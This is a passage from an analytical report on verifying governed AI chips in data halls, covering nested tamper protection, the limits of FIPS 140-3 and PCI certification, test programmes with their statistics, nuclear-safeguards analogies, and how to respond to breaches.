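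The site visits could fill this gap, but NVIDIA says they are meant to confirm where products are, which an inspector can do by identifying the machines without examining any packages. The software and the visits support each other against simple diversion. A GPU that stops reporting gives inspectors a reason to visit, and a dummy server that passes a hurried visit can't report as a GPU. They also share a weakness, because the company that sells the chips also writes the software and sends the inspectors.

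The visits would provide more evidence of any tampering if NVIDIA or a government chose racks at random, tested the chips in them with the network disconnected, and fitted seals to check on the next visit. Visitors already in the data hall could do this for little more than the cost of the extra hours.

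## Test the whole arrangement before relying on it

If a verifier finds a flaw after the owner has installed the chips, fixing it may take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that protective hardware built into AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work at the manufacturer to displace unprotected chips in frontier development. A corrected design would probably take about as long, although an enclosure that fits around existing machines could be ready sooner.

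Laboratories have tested sealed cryptographic devices against published standards since the 1990s, but the certificates they issue cover only part of a nested arrangement.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for devices that protect sensitive but unclassified data with cryptography. The US standards agency NIST runs the certification programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and manufacturers hire accredited laboratories to test their devices. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for companies that build on its chips, summarises the physical requirements at the standard's four levels, each of which adds to the one before.

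| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Tamper-evident materials that also hide the internal workings |
| 3 | A hard enclosure that senses tampering at its covers and doors and erases secrets, plus identifiable seals and testing or protection for abnormal operating conditions |
| 4 | Sensing and response across the whole enclosure, plus built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults |

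The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters for an AI server because a Level 3 device may sense tampering only at its lid. An attacker can then look for a way through one of its walls.

The laboratories' tools indicate what kind of attacker they test against. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* suggests knives, jeweller's screwdrivers, dental picks, a rotary tool, a hammer, chisels and a heat gun, along with an oscilloscope and a temperature chamber. Laboratories can choose other tools, but the list includes nothing like a focused ion beam machine. The standard itself, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers. NIST also warns that conformance does not ensure that a device is secure. A Level 4 certificate is good evidence that a device can resist a skilled thief with a workshop,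 but much weaker evidence that it can resist a state laboratory.

A designer should check which version of the rules a certificate is based on. FIPS 140-3 relies on the 2012 edition of an international standard, but the third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), is now out. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* dates the latest official guidance to 20 November 2026 and lists a new item on environmental testing. Certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, and NIST tells agencies not to buy from that list.

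The certificate also covers only one declared boundary. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a hardware security module whose outer case has a seal, tamper switches under the lid and baffles behind the vents. The Level 3 boundary is the smaller module inside. The case may well be useful, but it is not a second certified layer.

Two certificates may also cover the same design. NIST lets a company sell another manufacturer's certified module under its own name, so a designer who buys two brands for diversity could end up with identical devices.

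### Scoring attacks

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, rates how hard an attack is by giving it points for the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the design it needs. The payment-card industry uses a similar method for the modules that protect PINs and card keys. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021), version 4.0 of the rules, requires that defeating the tamper response score at least 26 points per device, and that extracting a key by penetrating the device score at least 35.

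These totals combine the work of identifying an attack with the work of carrying it out for the first time, which resemble *F* and *c* in the cost formula *F* + *n* × *c*. At least 13 of the 26 points, and 15 of the 35, must come from carrying it out. This rule excludes devices that are trivial to open once someone has worked out how, even if working it out is hard. The rule makes sense when the owner has thousands of chips. But the points don't measure money, so multiplying them by 10,000 doesn't give the cost of opening 10,000 devices.

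Adding up the scores of nested layers is also misleading. Suppose, using invented scores, that an attack on a server's enclosure is rated at 20 points and an attack on the package inside at 28, for a sum of 48. If both attacks use the same specialists and laboratory, an evaluator who scored the whole path as one attack would count them only once and might arrive at 32. The enclosure would then add 4 points to the package's score instead of 20.

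Common Criteria lets one product build on another's certificate, so a product can inherit flaws as well as assurance. *Chain of trust* (2024) mapped the references between certified products and found that more than 10% of the products rely on the security functions of a dozen chips. Most of these dependencies are in smartcards. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have found critical flaws in products with high assurance levels, including some that let an attacker recover private keys. A designer with two certified products should therefore find out which chip is inside each.

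### When the room counts as protection

Payment rules account for outer layers more than FIPS 140-3 does. PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Security Requirements* (2012) introduced two tiers of approval that differ only in their physical tests. Under version 4.0 of the requirements, the manufacturer states whether a module is only for a "controlled environment", as defined in ISO 13491-2. A module with that restriction loses its approval if it is used outside such an environment, according to Wolf & Company's *PTS HSM Security Requirements Version 3 Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. The current edition of ISO 13491-2 (ISO, 2023) covers both the devices and how their users manage them.

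This is reasonable for a bank, which has good reason to guard the room because it would lose money if somebody stole its customers' PINs. But the laboratory tests only the module, and the approval also depends on the room's security. PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS HSM Technical FAQs v4* (2021) explains that the standard covers a module until its first delivery to the place of use, and that the payment brands are responsible for how customers deploy it.

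Several of these assumptions fail when the room's owner is the suspect.

| Assumption | What changes for governed chips |
|---|---|
| The room limits an attacker's time and tools | The owner can bring in any equipment and work undisturbed |
| The operator looks after the device and accepts the remaining risk | The operator is the possible attacker, and the verifier bears the risk |
| Practice samples are hard to get | The owner has thousands |
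| Outsiders know little about the design | A state may have helped to build it |
| The manufacturer can choose the laboratory | The manufacturer may answer to the owner's government |

NIST's predecessor standard, which introduced the four levels in 1994, was written for settings ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location. A chip in a hall guarded by its owner should be treated as unprotected, so a verifier that doesn't control the room should not accept weaker tamper protection because the room is guarded.

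The payment industry has a better precedent for split control. PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS PIN Technical FAQs v3* (2021) covers cloud providers that keep their modules in somebody else's data centre. The data centre's staff must have no logical access to the modules. Cameras must send their images to a server that the cloud provider controls at another site, and nobody may open the cabinets alone. With the verifier in the cloud provider's place, these rules would give a governed hall much of what it needs. However, they allow two approved employees of the data centre to open a cabinet together, and a governed hall would have to forbid this because both employees would work for the suspect.

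Newer rules place more emphasis on the surroundings. *PCI SSC Publishes PCI PTS HSM v5.0* (Malone, 2026) announced a new version of the payment standard on 18 May 2026. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, it adds an evaluation module called HSM Solution Security and requires laboratories to review source code for some requirements. The older rules will overlap with it for a while, since the Council's *Extension of PCI PTS HSM v4 Security Requirements* (2026) describes a policy of at least 12 months between major versions. Anyone who uses the scores from version 4.0 should check them against version 5.0.

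There is also a specification for testing cryptographic modules in the field. iTeh Standards' *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* lists its contents, which include the competence of field testers and assumptions about the surroundings at each security level. The specification could help a verifier test an installed server, but it covers the module rather than a path through the hall.

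### The record of Level 4 devices

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with Level 4 certificates in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines. They found no public break of any of them, although an older IBM coprocessor was successfully attacked. This is a better record than that of seals, since simple methods defeated every seal in the Los Alamos and Argonne tests.

It is weak evidence about states, however, because nobody knows how many skilled teams have tried. Academic researchers have little reason to spend years on an expensive device that few people own, and the makers publish little about its sensors. An intelligence agency that succeeded would keep quiet, so the public record would look the same either way. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state attackers among the open problems for AI chips.

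Even a perfect tamper-protection record for small coprocessors would be hard to apply to GPU servers, which need cooling and frequent repairs, and a new enclosure for such a server has no record of its own.

### A test programme

A designer could test a nested arrangement in five stages:

1. **Each layer alone.** Testers get the full design, many samples and as much time as an owner would have. They report separately what it cost to devise an attack and what it cost to repeat it.
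2. **The whole path.** One team starts outside the hall and keeps its tools and knowledge as it moves inwards. A comparison team of similar skill attacks only the package, without having worked on the outer layers. If the first team opens the package much faster, something it learned or built on the way helped.
3. **One layer disabled.** The verifier switches off each layer in turn and repeats the attack, then does the same for shared services such as power, clocks and the network. If the rack's alarm stops when the hall's system is off, the two were never separate.
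4. **The owner's help.** Guards open doors for the testers, technicians lend their badges, and the repair log contains convenient faults.
5. **After every change.** A new firmware version, supplier or cooling design may undo an earlier result. NIST's programme already makes laboratories assess which tests to repeat when a manufacturer changes a certified module.

Without the comparison team, the verifier can't tell whether the package was weak or the work on the server made it easier to open. In an invented example, if the comparison team needs 40 weeks to open the package and the path team needs 25, the outer layers reduced the package's protection by 15 weeks. The comparison team is easy to leave out because it makes the programme more expensive and doesn't find a new way in.

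Guards and inspectors shouldn't know which visits are tests, since people who expect an attack look harder. The verifier should choose the testers, and under a treaty each side could send its own team. A laboratory that depends on the chipmaker for future contracts is a poor choice for the later stages.

### Recording shared weaknesses

If the test team can't get past a layer, the verifier should open it for them so they can go on to test the layers behind it. In the invented results below, testers made 40 attempts on a server and the packages inside it.

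| | Package beaten | Package held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server beaten | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Server held, then opened for the testers | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The server's protection failed in 25% of the 40 attempts and the package's in 20%. If these failures were unrelated, both would fail together in about 5% of attempts, or two. They failed together in six. With these totals, chance alone would produce an overlap that large in only about one of every 800 sets of 40 attempts.

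The table shows that something connects the layers but not what it is. For each attempt, the testers should also write down:

- the equipment they used at each layer, and whether they already had it from an earlier one
- the documents, software flaws and contacts that helped them
- when each alarm sounded, by what route it travelled, and who responded
- which people did the decisive work
- why the attempt failed, if it did

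If all six double successes depended on the same flaw in a controller, the designer can replace the controller in one layer. If they all came from one highly skilled team, changing suppliers won't help much, because the team's skill explains the successes. Comparing results within each team distinguishes the two explanations if every team makes several attempts.

### How much a clean result proves

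Suppose nobody gets through in *n* independent attempts. If each attempt has a true chance *p* of success, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest value of *p* still plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Attempts without a success | Chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

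Thirty attempted attacks would be a large test programme for hardware of this kind, but even if all of them failed, the results would support only a claim that an attack succeeds less than about 10% of the time. One success among the thirty would raise that limit to about 15%. The designer would then fix the flaw, and the count would have to start again for the new design.

Real attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. If three teams make ten attempts each and every team repeats its favourite method, the thirty attempts may provide little more evidence than three, which would support only a limit of 63%. The result also applies only to attackers like the testers, so even many failed attempts would not show that a state with better equipment would fail.

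The larger numbers of attempts would cost too much. If each attempt cost $500,000, an invented figure, 30 would cost $15 million and 3,000 would cost $1.5 billion. The 100,000 GPUs in the earlier hypothetical hall would be worth $4 billion. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that protective hardware becomes a significant burden when it adds 1 to 2% to costs in ordinary circumstances, or 5% where regulations require it. Five per cent of the GPUs' value is $200 million, which would have to cover both the hardware and the testing. Many halls could share one test programme, but only if they used the same design, and any flaw in that design would then affect them all.

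Testing each layer separately can support a low failure rate for the whole arrangement only if the layers fail independently. If each of three layers withstands 30 attempts, each layer's chance of failure is limited to about 10%. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%, the same limit that 3,000 failed attempts on the whole arrangement would give. But the 90 attempts didn't test independence. If a tenth of each layer's failures had a shared cause, the beta-factor calculation would give about 1.1%. With no evidence of independence, the safe limit is that of a single layer, 10%.

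The same 90 tests are therefore compatible with claims that differ by a factor of 100. A verifier who is told that all the layers will fail together in fewer than one in 1,000 attacks should ask for the argument that the layers fail independently. Tests can show that such an argument is false, as the 40 attempts did, but a verifier cannot afford enough tests to do without one.

### Open or secret designs

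Much of that argument depends on how many people can examine the design. A secret design slows an attacker, who must take devices apart to find the sensors. This work adds to *F* but not to *c*. Under the invented package-opening costs used earlier, $20 million of extra research raises the total by 40% for a thief who wants one key, but by less than 4% for an owner who wants to free 10,000 chips.

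Petrie and Aarne suggest that the makers of Level 4 devices publish so little because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. They still want governed hardware to be open source and auditable, since each country needs to be sure its rival hasn't planted a backdoor. If a chip's overall design is a trade secret, they propose putting the rule-checking logic in a separate block that outsiders can inspect.

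Publishing a chip design is riskier than publishing software, because an update may fix a flaw that a reader finds in software, but a flaw in silicon stays for the life of the chip. Specialists from all sides should therefore examine the design before manufacture, when they can correct a flaw by revising a drawing instead of replacing a fleet. They need to see the package, server and hall designs together, or they will miss a component that all three share. The design could be published more widely once it has been corrected.

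Some information should stay secret, mainly values that differ between devices, such as keys and the exact electrical properties of each mesh. Learning one device's values doesn't help an attacker defeat another. A sensor position shared by every server is a much weaker secret, because an attacker can learn it for the whole fleet from one dismantled machine or one former employee. Testers should have that information from the start, so that their results still apply after it leaks.

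## Decide what still counts after one layer is breached

No affordable test programme can rule out a breach, so the verifier and the owner should agree in advance on rules for deciding whether the remaining layers can still be trusted, which past reports to discard and which chips may keep running. If they wait until an alarm sounds, evidence could be lost while they argue.

### A response procedure

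The same steps work for a broken seal, a missing signal, a stolen key or an intruder in the hall.

1. Preserve the evidence. Cut the rack's outside network links but leave its power on, because its memory may show what happened. Photograph the seal before anyone touches it. Copy the alarm log, the enclosure's counter and the camera footage to storage that the verifier controls.
2. Establish the period of exposure. It starts at the last check that the verifier still trusts, which may be long before the alarm, and ends when somebody rechecks the hardware.
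3. Separate accident from attack, using records that the suspect could not have written.
4. Find out whether the fault is local or a class break. Try to reproduce it on a spare device of the same design, and examine more of the installed ones.
5. List every layer that shares the cause, using the grid of designers, suppliers, staff, keys and power circuits. Treat those layers as unknown until someone has checked them.
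6. Isolate the affected hardware, then recheck it or retire it. Isolated hardware stays off the network, and the verifier accepts none of its reports. Retired hardware never returns to the approved list.
7. Write down why any hardware is returning to service and who agreed. The owner's staff should not make that decision alone.

| Event | Possible innocent cause | Sign of a class break | Check first |
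|---|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | A technician snagged it during a repair | Other seals of that model have similar marks | The enclosure's record of openings |
| Missing signal | A network switch failed | The same model of sensor goes silent in other halls | Readings stored during the gap |
| Stolen key | A clerk registered one key twice | Copies of several machines' keys appear | Every report the key signed |
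| Intruder in the hall | A visitor took a wrong turn | The same badge opens doors at other sites | Racks within the intruder's reach |

An automatic response can destroy evidence. If an enclosure erases its keys, its controller should record which sensor tripped, using memory that the erasure doesn't affect. Otherwise, investigators who find the rack dead will not be able to tell whether someone drilled into it or a thermometer failed.

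Nuclear inspectors already have a method for the fourth step. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary describes a follow-up sampling plan, which inspectors calculate after the original sample turns up a defect. In the hall of 100,000 chips, for example, finding one altered chip might lead inspectors to ask whether there are 100 more, which would take 2,950 checks instead of the original 300.

### How far to trust the remaining layers

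The defeat of one layer is evidence about how strong the attacker is. In the earlier example, 10% of attackers were strong and beat each layer 80% of the time, and the rest were weak and did so 2% of the time. After someone deliberately defeats one layer, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the attacker is strong:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.08 / 0.098 ≈ 82%

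The chance that the next layer is breached is then 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.02, or about 66%, compared with about 10% before the first breach. The chance that both remaining layers are breached rises from 6% to 52%. A verifier who kept using 10% for each layer and multiplied the two would estimate that chance at 1%.

A different starting guess would change the exact figures, but the estimates would still jump. If the verifier had thought there was only a 1% chance of a strong attacker, the defeat of one layer would raise that to 29%, and the chance of the next layer being defeated would rise from 3% to 24%.

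How much we learn from a defeat also depends on how hard the layer was to beat. Suppose the first layer is an ordinary seal, which weak attackers defeat 70% of the time and strong ones 95%. Its defeat raises the chance that the attacker is strong only from 10% to 13%, because weak attackers usually defeat it too. A defeated package is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the other layers than a defeated seal is.

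When friendly researchers find and report a flaw in one layer, that layer becomes weaker against everyone. But nobody has attacked the hall, so the verifier has no new reason to think the attacker it faces is strong. The other layers keep their original ratings unless they share the flaw.

### When there is an innocent explanation

All of this assumes that the breach was deliberate, but many breaches won't be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of the broken seals in a hall were broken deliberately and the rest through repair errors. Suppose also that independent repair records match the damage in 90% of the errors but only 10% of the attacks.

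| What the verifier knows | Chance the breach was deliberate | Chance the attacker is strong | Chance the next layer would fall to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | None | 10% | 10% |
| A seal is broken | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Independent records match a repair error | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| Independent records don't match one | 69% | 60% | 48% |
| Somebody certainly broke it on purpose | 100% | 82% | 66% |

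A well-documented repair error therefore returns the estimates almost to their starting values. But the documents have to come from someone other than the owner, who could cut a seal on purpose and write a repair log to explain it. If a matching log is equally likely after a deliberate breach and after a repair error, it is not evidence for either, and the chance of a deliberate breach stays at 20%. Footage sent straight to the verifier and fault codes the machine signed before the repair are stronger evidence.

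Prompt reporting also helps, because a call within the hour leaves inspectors only a short gap to investigate. IAEA rules normally require notice by the fastest means available when a seal breaks by accident or in an emergency. An owner who waits until the next visit to report the break lengthens the gap and loses some credibility.

The verifier should also count the accidents. If an honest hall has three a year on average, ten or more in one year would happen by chance about once in 900 years. Baker and colleagues worry that a state could combine many ambiguous violations into one serious one. They suggest applying a partial penalty, or a penalty with some probability, even when no single incident is conclusive. This would deter the strategy but also punish some honest owners, so a rule based on an agreed number of incidents seems easier to defend.

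The rack still needs a recheck even if there is a convincing explanation for the broken seal, because somebody else could have used the opening while the seal was broken.

### Why inner breaches reach further back

Suppose cameras that report to the verifier show an intruder in one aisle for 12 minutes. The intruder could have reached 20 racks, which hold 1,440 GPUs. Inspectors can check those racks for broken seals, extra openings recorded by the enclosures, and any devices the intruder left behind, since a small device can keep working long after a short visit. Reports from before the break-in remain valid, as do reports from racks the intruder could not have reached.

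A forged chip identity does more damage. Suppose two machines in different places sign with the same chip's key. The verifier knows that a copy exists but not when somebody made it. If inspectors last examined that package 14 months ago, all of its reports since then are in doubt, and so are earlier ones if the theft could have happened before delivery. The server and hall may have their own evidence for the same period, but the verifier has to discard any record that relied on the chip's signature.

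The doubt also extends to other chips of the same design. The first theft proves that somebody has already paid *F*, the cost of finding a method, so opening the next package will cost only $50,000 under the invented figures used earlier. The layers around each chip of that design are now its main protection.

Investigators also need to explain why the server and the hall raised no alarm. If someone opened the package inside the hall, they got past both layers, perhaps because the sensors missed them or the owner's staff helped. Or the attacker may have come over the network, copied the key in the factory, or worked on a chip that had left for repair. Investigators should rule out each of these before they rely on the outer layers to compensate for the breached package.

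The verifier can know how long a hall breach lasted only if someone other than the attacker recorded when it began and ended. When the suspect owns the hall and runs its cameras, the suspect has had access since the hall was built. The verifier then has to treat every exposure as starting at the last inspection of the inner layers.

### Paired devices in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with broken seals and failed cameras for decades. They try to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that nobody has altered or moved an item since they last measured it. They do this through containment (walls, containers and seals) and surveillance (cameras and other monitors).

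When material is hard to measure again, the IAEA prefers *dual containment and surveillance*. Its guidance on designing spent-fuel facilities requires at least two approved devices on every plausible route for removing material. The devices must work independently, and no single method of tampering or cause of failure may defeat both. Designers normally achieve this by using devices based on different physical principles, such as a seal and a camera. The agency calls two copies of the same device a single system with backup, which protects against a worn-out part but not against an attacker who knows how to beat that model. By this rule, two identical meshes around a server count as one layer with backup.

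The IAEA's 2001 glossary divides results into three kinds. An *acceptable* result means the device worked as specified, its data agree with the operator's declarations and nobody can find evidence of tampering. A *not acceptable* result may come from a broken seal or just from the lights going out in front of a camera. An *inconclusive* result may come from normal work that the operator declared in advance, which in a data hall would include an approved repair.

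When a seal and a camera are used as a pair, the result is acceptable only if both pass. A good seal doesn't make up for an inconclusive camera, but it does reduce the follow-up work, because the agency's design guidance allows lighter recovery measures when only one of the two has failed. The facility's plan sets out that follow-up in advance. In a data hall, if the camera failed but the seal was intact, inspectors might recheck a sample of the chips in the rack. If both failed, they would recheck all 72.

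This approach avoids both ignoring a failure because another device looks fine and treating every failure as cheating. According to the IAEA glossary, an anomaly in a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that material is missing. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, similarly says that a missed inspection goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. IAEA staff confirm the result, review the reasons and ask the state to correct the problem.

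### Restoring continuity of knowledge

Inspectors ultimately resolve an anomaly by measuring the nuclear material again. According to an Argonne National Laboratory report on storing spent fuel for 50 years or more, the IAEA records a cask's gamma-ray pattern as a fingerprint when the cask goes into a dry storage silo. If both devices later fail, inspectors take a second fingerprint and compare it with the first.

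The comparison becomes harder with time because the fuel's fingerprint changes as it decays. Little radiation escapes from the fuel in the middle of a cask, and neighbouring casks interfere with neutron measurements. Some Canadian-type casks have a hollow tube for a detector, which makes the readings much more accurate. The tube has to be built in from the start, so Argonne recommends designing casks with verification in mind.

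Facilities can also limit how much needs remeasuring. According to the IAEA guidance, inspectors usually treat receiving, packaging and long-term storage as separate accounting areas, and concentrate on the area where the record was interrupted. A data hall could do the same by giving each row its own inventory, seals and sensor power supply. A power cut to one row's sensors would then put a few hundred chips in doubt instead of 100,000.

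Remeasurement shows what is there now, which isn't always enough. Monitoring under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal broke off in February 2021. In 2023 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency was still seeking agreement on measures to improve the agency's knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges and their parts (IAEA, 2023). Counting the centrifuges at known sites would not show how many Iran had made in the meantime. The problem is worse with AI chips, because a chip that ran a forbidden training job last month can look the same as one that didn't.

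### What remeasurement could mean for a chip

Inspectors can't open a GPU package, look inside and put it back into service. They can check it in several other ways, but each leaves some questions unanswered.

| Test | What it can establish | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh signature with the network disconnected | The key is in this rack | Whether a copy exists elsewhere |
| X-ray or electrical measurements, compared with earlier ones | The package looks and behaves as it did | Small changes, and thefts that left no mark |
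| Taking apart a random sample | Those chips match the approved design | The chips that remain |
| Rerunning part of the declared work | The declared work gives the declared results | Work that nobody declared |
| Power records for the gap | Roughly how much the chips computed | What they computed |

The second test needs a baseline from before installation. It also needs to allow for ageing, since heat and use change a chip's electrical behaviour. Testers would need to try the comparison on chips they had altered themselves before anyone could rely on it to catch a skilled attacker.

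Destructive tests work well only against widespread tampering. Suppose all 72 GPUs in a rack are suspect, and a laboratory always recognises an altered chip. The sampling formula gives these numbers for a 95% chance of finding at least one, at the hypothetical price of $40,000 each:

| Altered chips in the rack | Chips to destroy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6 | $240,000 |
| 8 | 23 | $920,000 |
| 1 | 69 | $2.76 million |

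If the laboratory were looking for a single altered chip, it would have to destroy 69 chips to clear the other three, so retiring the whole rack would cost little more.

The last two tests concern what the chips did, which may matter more under a treaty than their condition. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning samples of declared work on trusted computers and checking that the total declared work fits measurements such as power use. After a breach, this could fill part of the gap in the chips' own records. The owner would have to keep the training data or the users' prompts, but Baker and colleagues suggest deleting them after a short period, perhaps days, to protect privacy. The work could then not be rerun if the breach came to light months later. They estimate that a month's storage adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data, so the obstacle is confidentiality. The owner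 could keep encrypted copies until the next full inspection, with a key that neither side can use alone.

A copied identity key is a harder case, because no test can show that every copy is gone. Under the IAEA's rule for its own equipment, the agency can't draw conclusions from a device's data if somebody compromises a component that is critical to the device's security. A verifier should likewise stop relying on a chip whose key has been copied. The chip might keep working inside a new enclosure that signs for it with a separate key, but the verifier would then be relying on the enclosure alone.

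Because rechecking a chip is difficult, designers should borrow another nuclear practice. Inspectors try to complete every measurement they will need before spent fuel goes into hard-to-reach storage, then monitor the fuel with paired devices. For chips, that means recording fingerprints and dismantling samples before anyone closes the enclosure. Afterwards, two different kinds of device should monitor each package's surroundings, so that the failure of one doesn't force the verifier to recheck the chips.

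### Pausing, erasing and destroying

The hardest decision is how much of the response should be automatic. Petrie and Aarne match the response to the threat, using erasure to protect secrets and permanent disablement to enforce limits on future use.

They describe several ways to disable a chip besides using microscopic fuses. Capacitors could store enough charge to burn out critical circuits, which would suit enclosures fitted around existing machines. A more experimental option is a reactive material on the chip's surface that destroys it with heat. Erasing a key stops a chip only if the chip needs something the key unlocks, such as its firmware, to run. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could revive every chip by obtaining that firmware just once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer.

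Permanent damage is expensive when the alarm is false. Baker and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour in one estimate. At that rate per GPU, a 72-GPU rack earns about $3,500 a day, so destroying it costs as much as leaving it idle for more than two years. Suppose a successful attack on the rack would do $10 million of harm and each response below would prevent all of it.

| Response | Cost to the owner | Worth doing if the chance of an attack exceeds |
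|---|---|---|
| Pause the rack for a day | $3,500 | 0.03% |
| Erase its keys and spend three days registering new ones | $10,400 | 0.1% |
| Destroy its GPUs | $2.88 million | 29% |

In the earlier example, there was a 20% chance that the seal had been broken deliberately. That easily justifies a pause or an erasure, but not destruction. The chance rises to 69% if no repair record matches, which would justify destruction if nothing less drastic worked. A pause is still better as long as the attacker can't undo it.

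Automatic destruction is therefore best reserved for an owner who openly breaks the agreement, because that owner can restore the power and remove the parts that enforce a pause. It should trigger when two different types of sensor indicate that someone is physically reaching those parts, not when a signal is missing or the outer seal is broken.

Saboteurs can also trigger the response deliberately. If any hole in the mesh destroys a rack, somebody with a drill and access to 20 racks can destroy $57.6 million worth of GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one, but this also gives a saboteur more ways to set it off. Requiring several parties to approve a destructive response would help, but they can't do so within the milliseconds that an enclosure may have. A reasonable division is to let the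 enclosure erase keys by itself and leave most permanent decisions to people.

Those people can escalate in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then investigating the suspicious site or activity more closely. If doubts remained, the verifier could use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows and, in extreme cases, demand that some or all of the chips be switched off. They note that a closer investigation takes the owner's time and money, which is a reason to handle seals carefully. But a rival could exploit this by raising suspicions to slow the owner down. At $2 per GPU-hour, pausing 100,000 GPUs costs $4.8 million a day, so an agreement should limit how long a pause can last without new evidence.

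The pressure to stop everything is strongest when a class break is suspected. Before pausing a whole fleet, the verifier should have a laboratory reproduce the attack on a chip the verifier obtained itself, because a saboteur could fake the evidence. Meanwhile, the verifier can isolate the exposed chips and those doing the most sensitive work. The others could keep running on one-day licences instead of one-week ones, provided that inspectors have recently checked their server and hall protections and that those protections don't share the flaw.

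Some chips will never be cleared, and scrapping all of them may be too expensive. The verifier could let the owner use them in small groups with no cables to the rest of the hall, and an inspector could check the cabling by eye. Each group could still run models that fit on a few chips to answer users' questions, but the groups would be of little use for a large training run.
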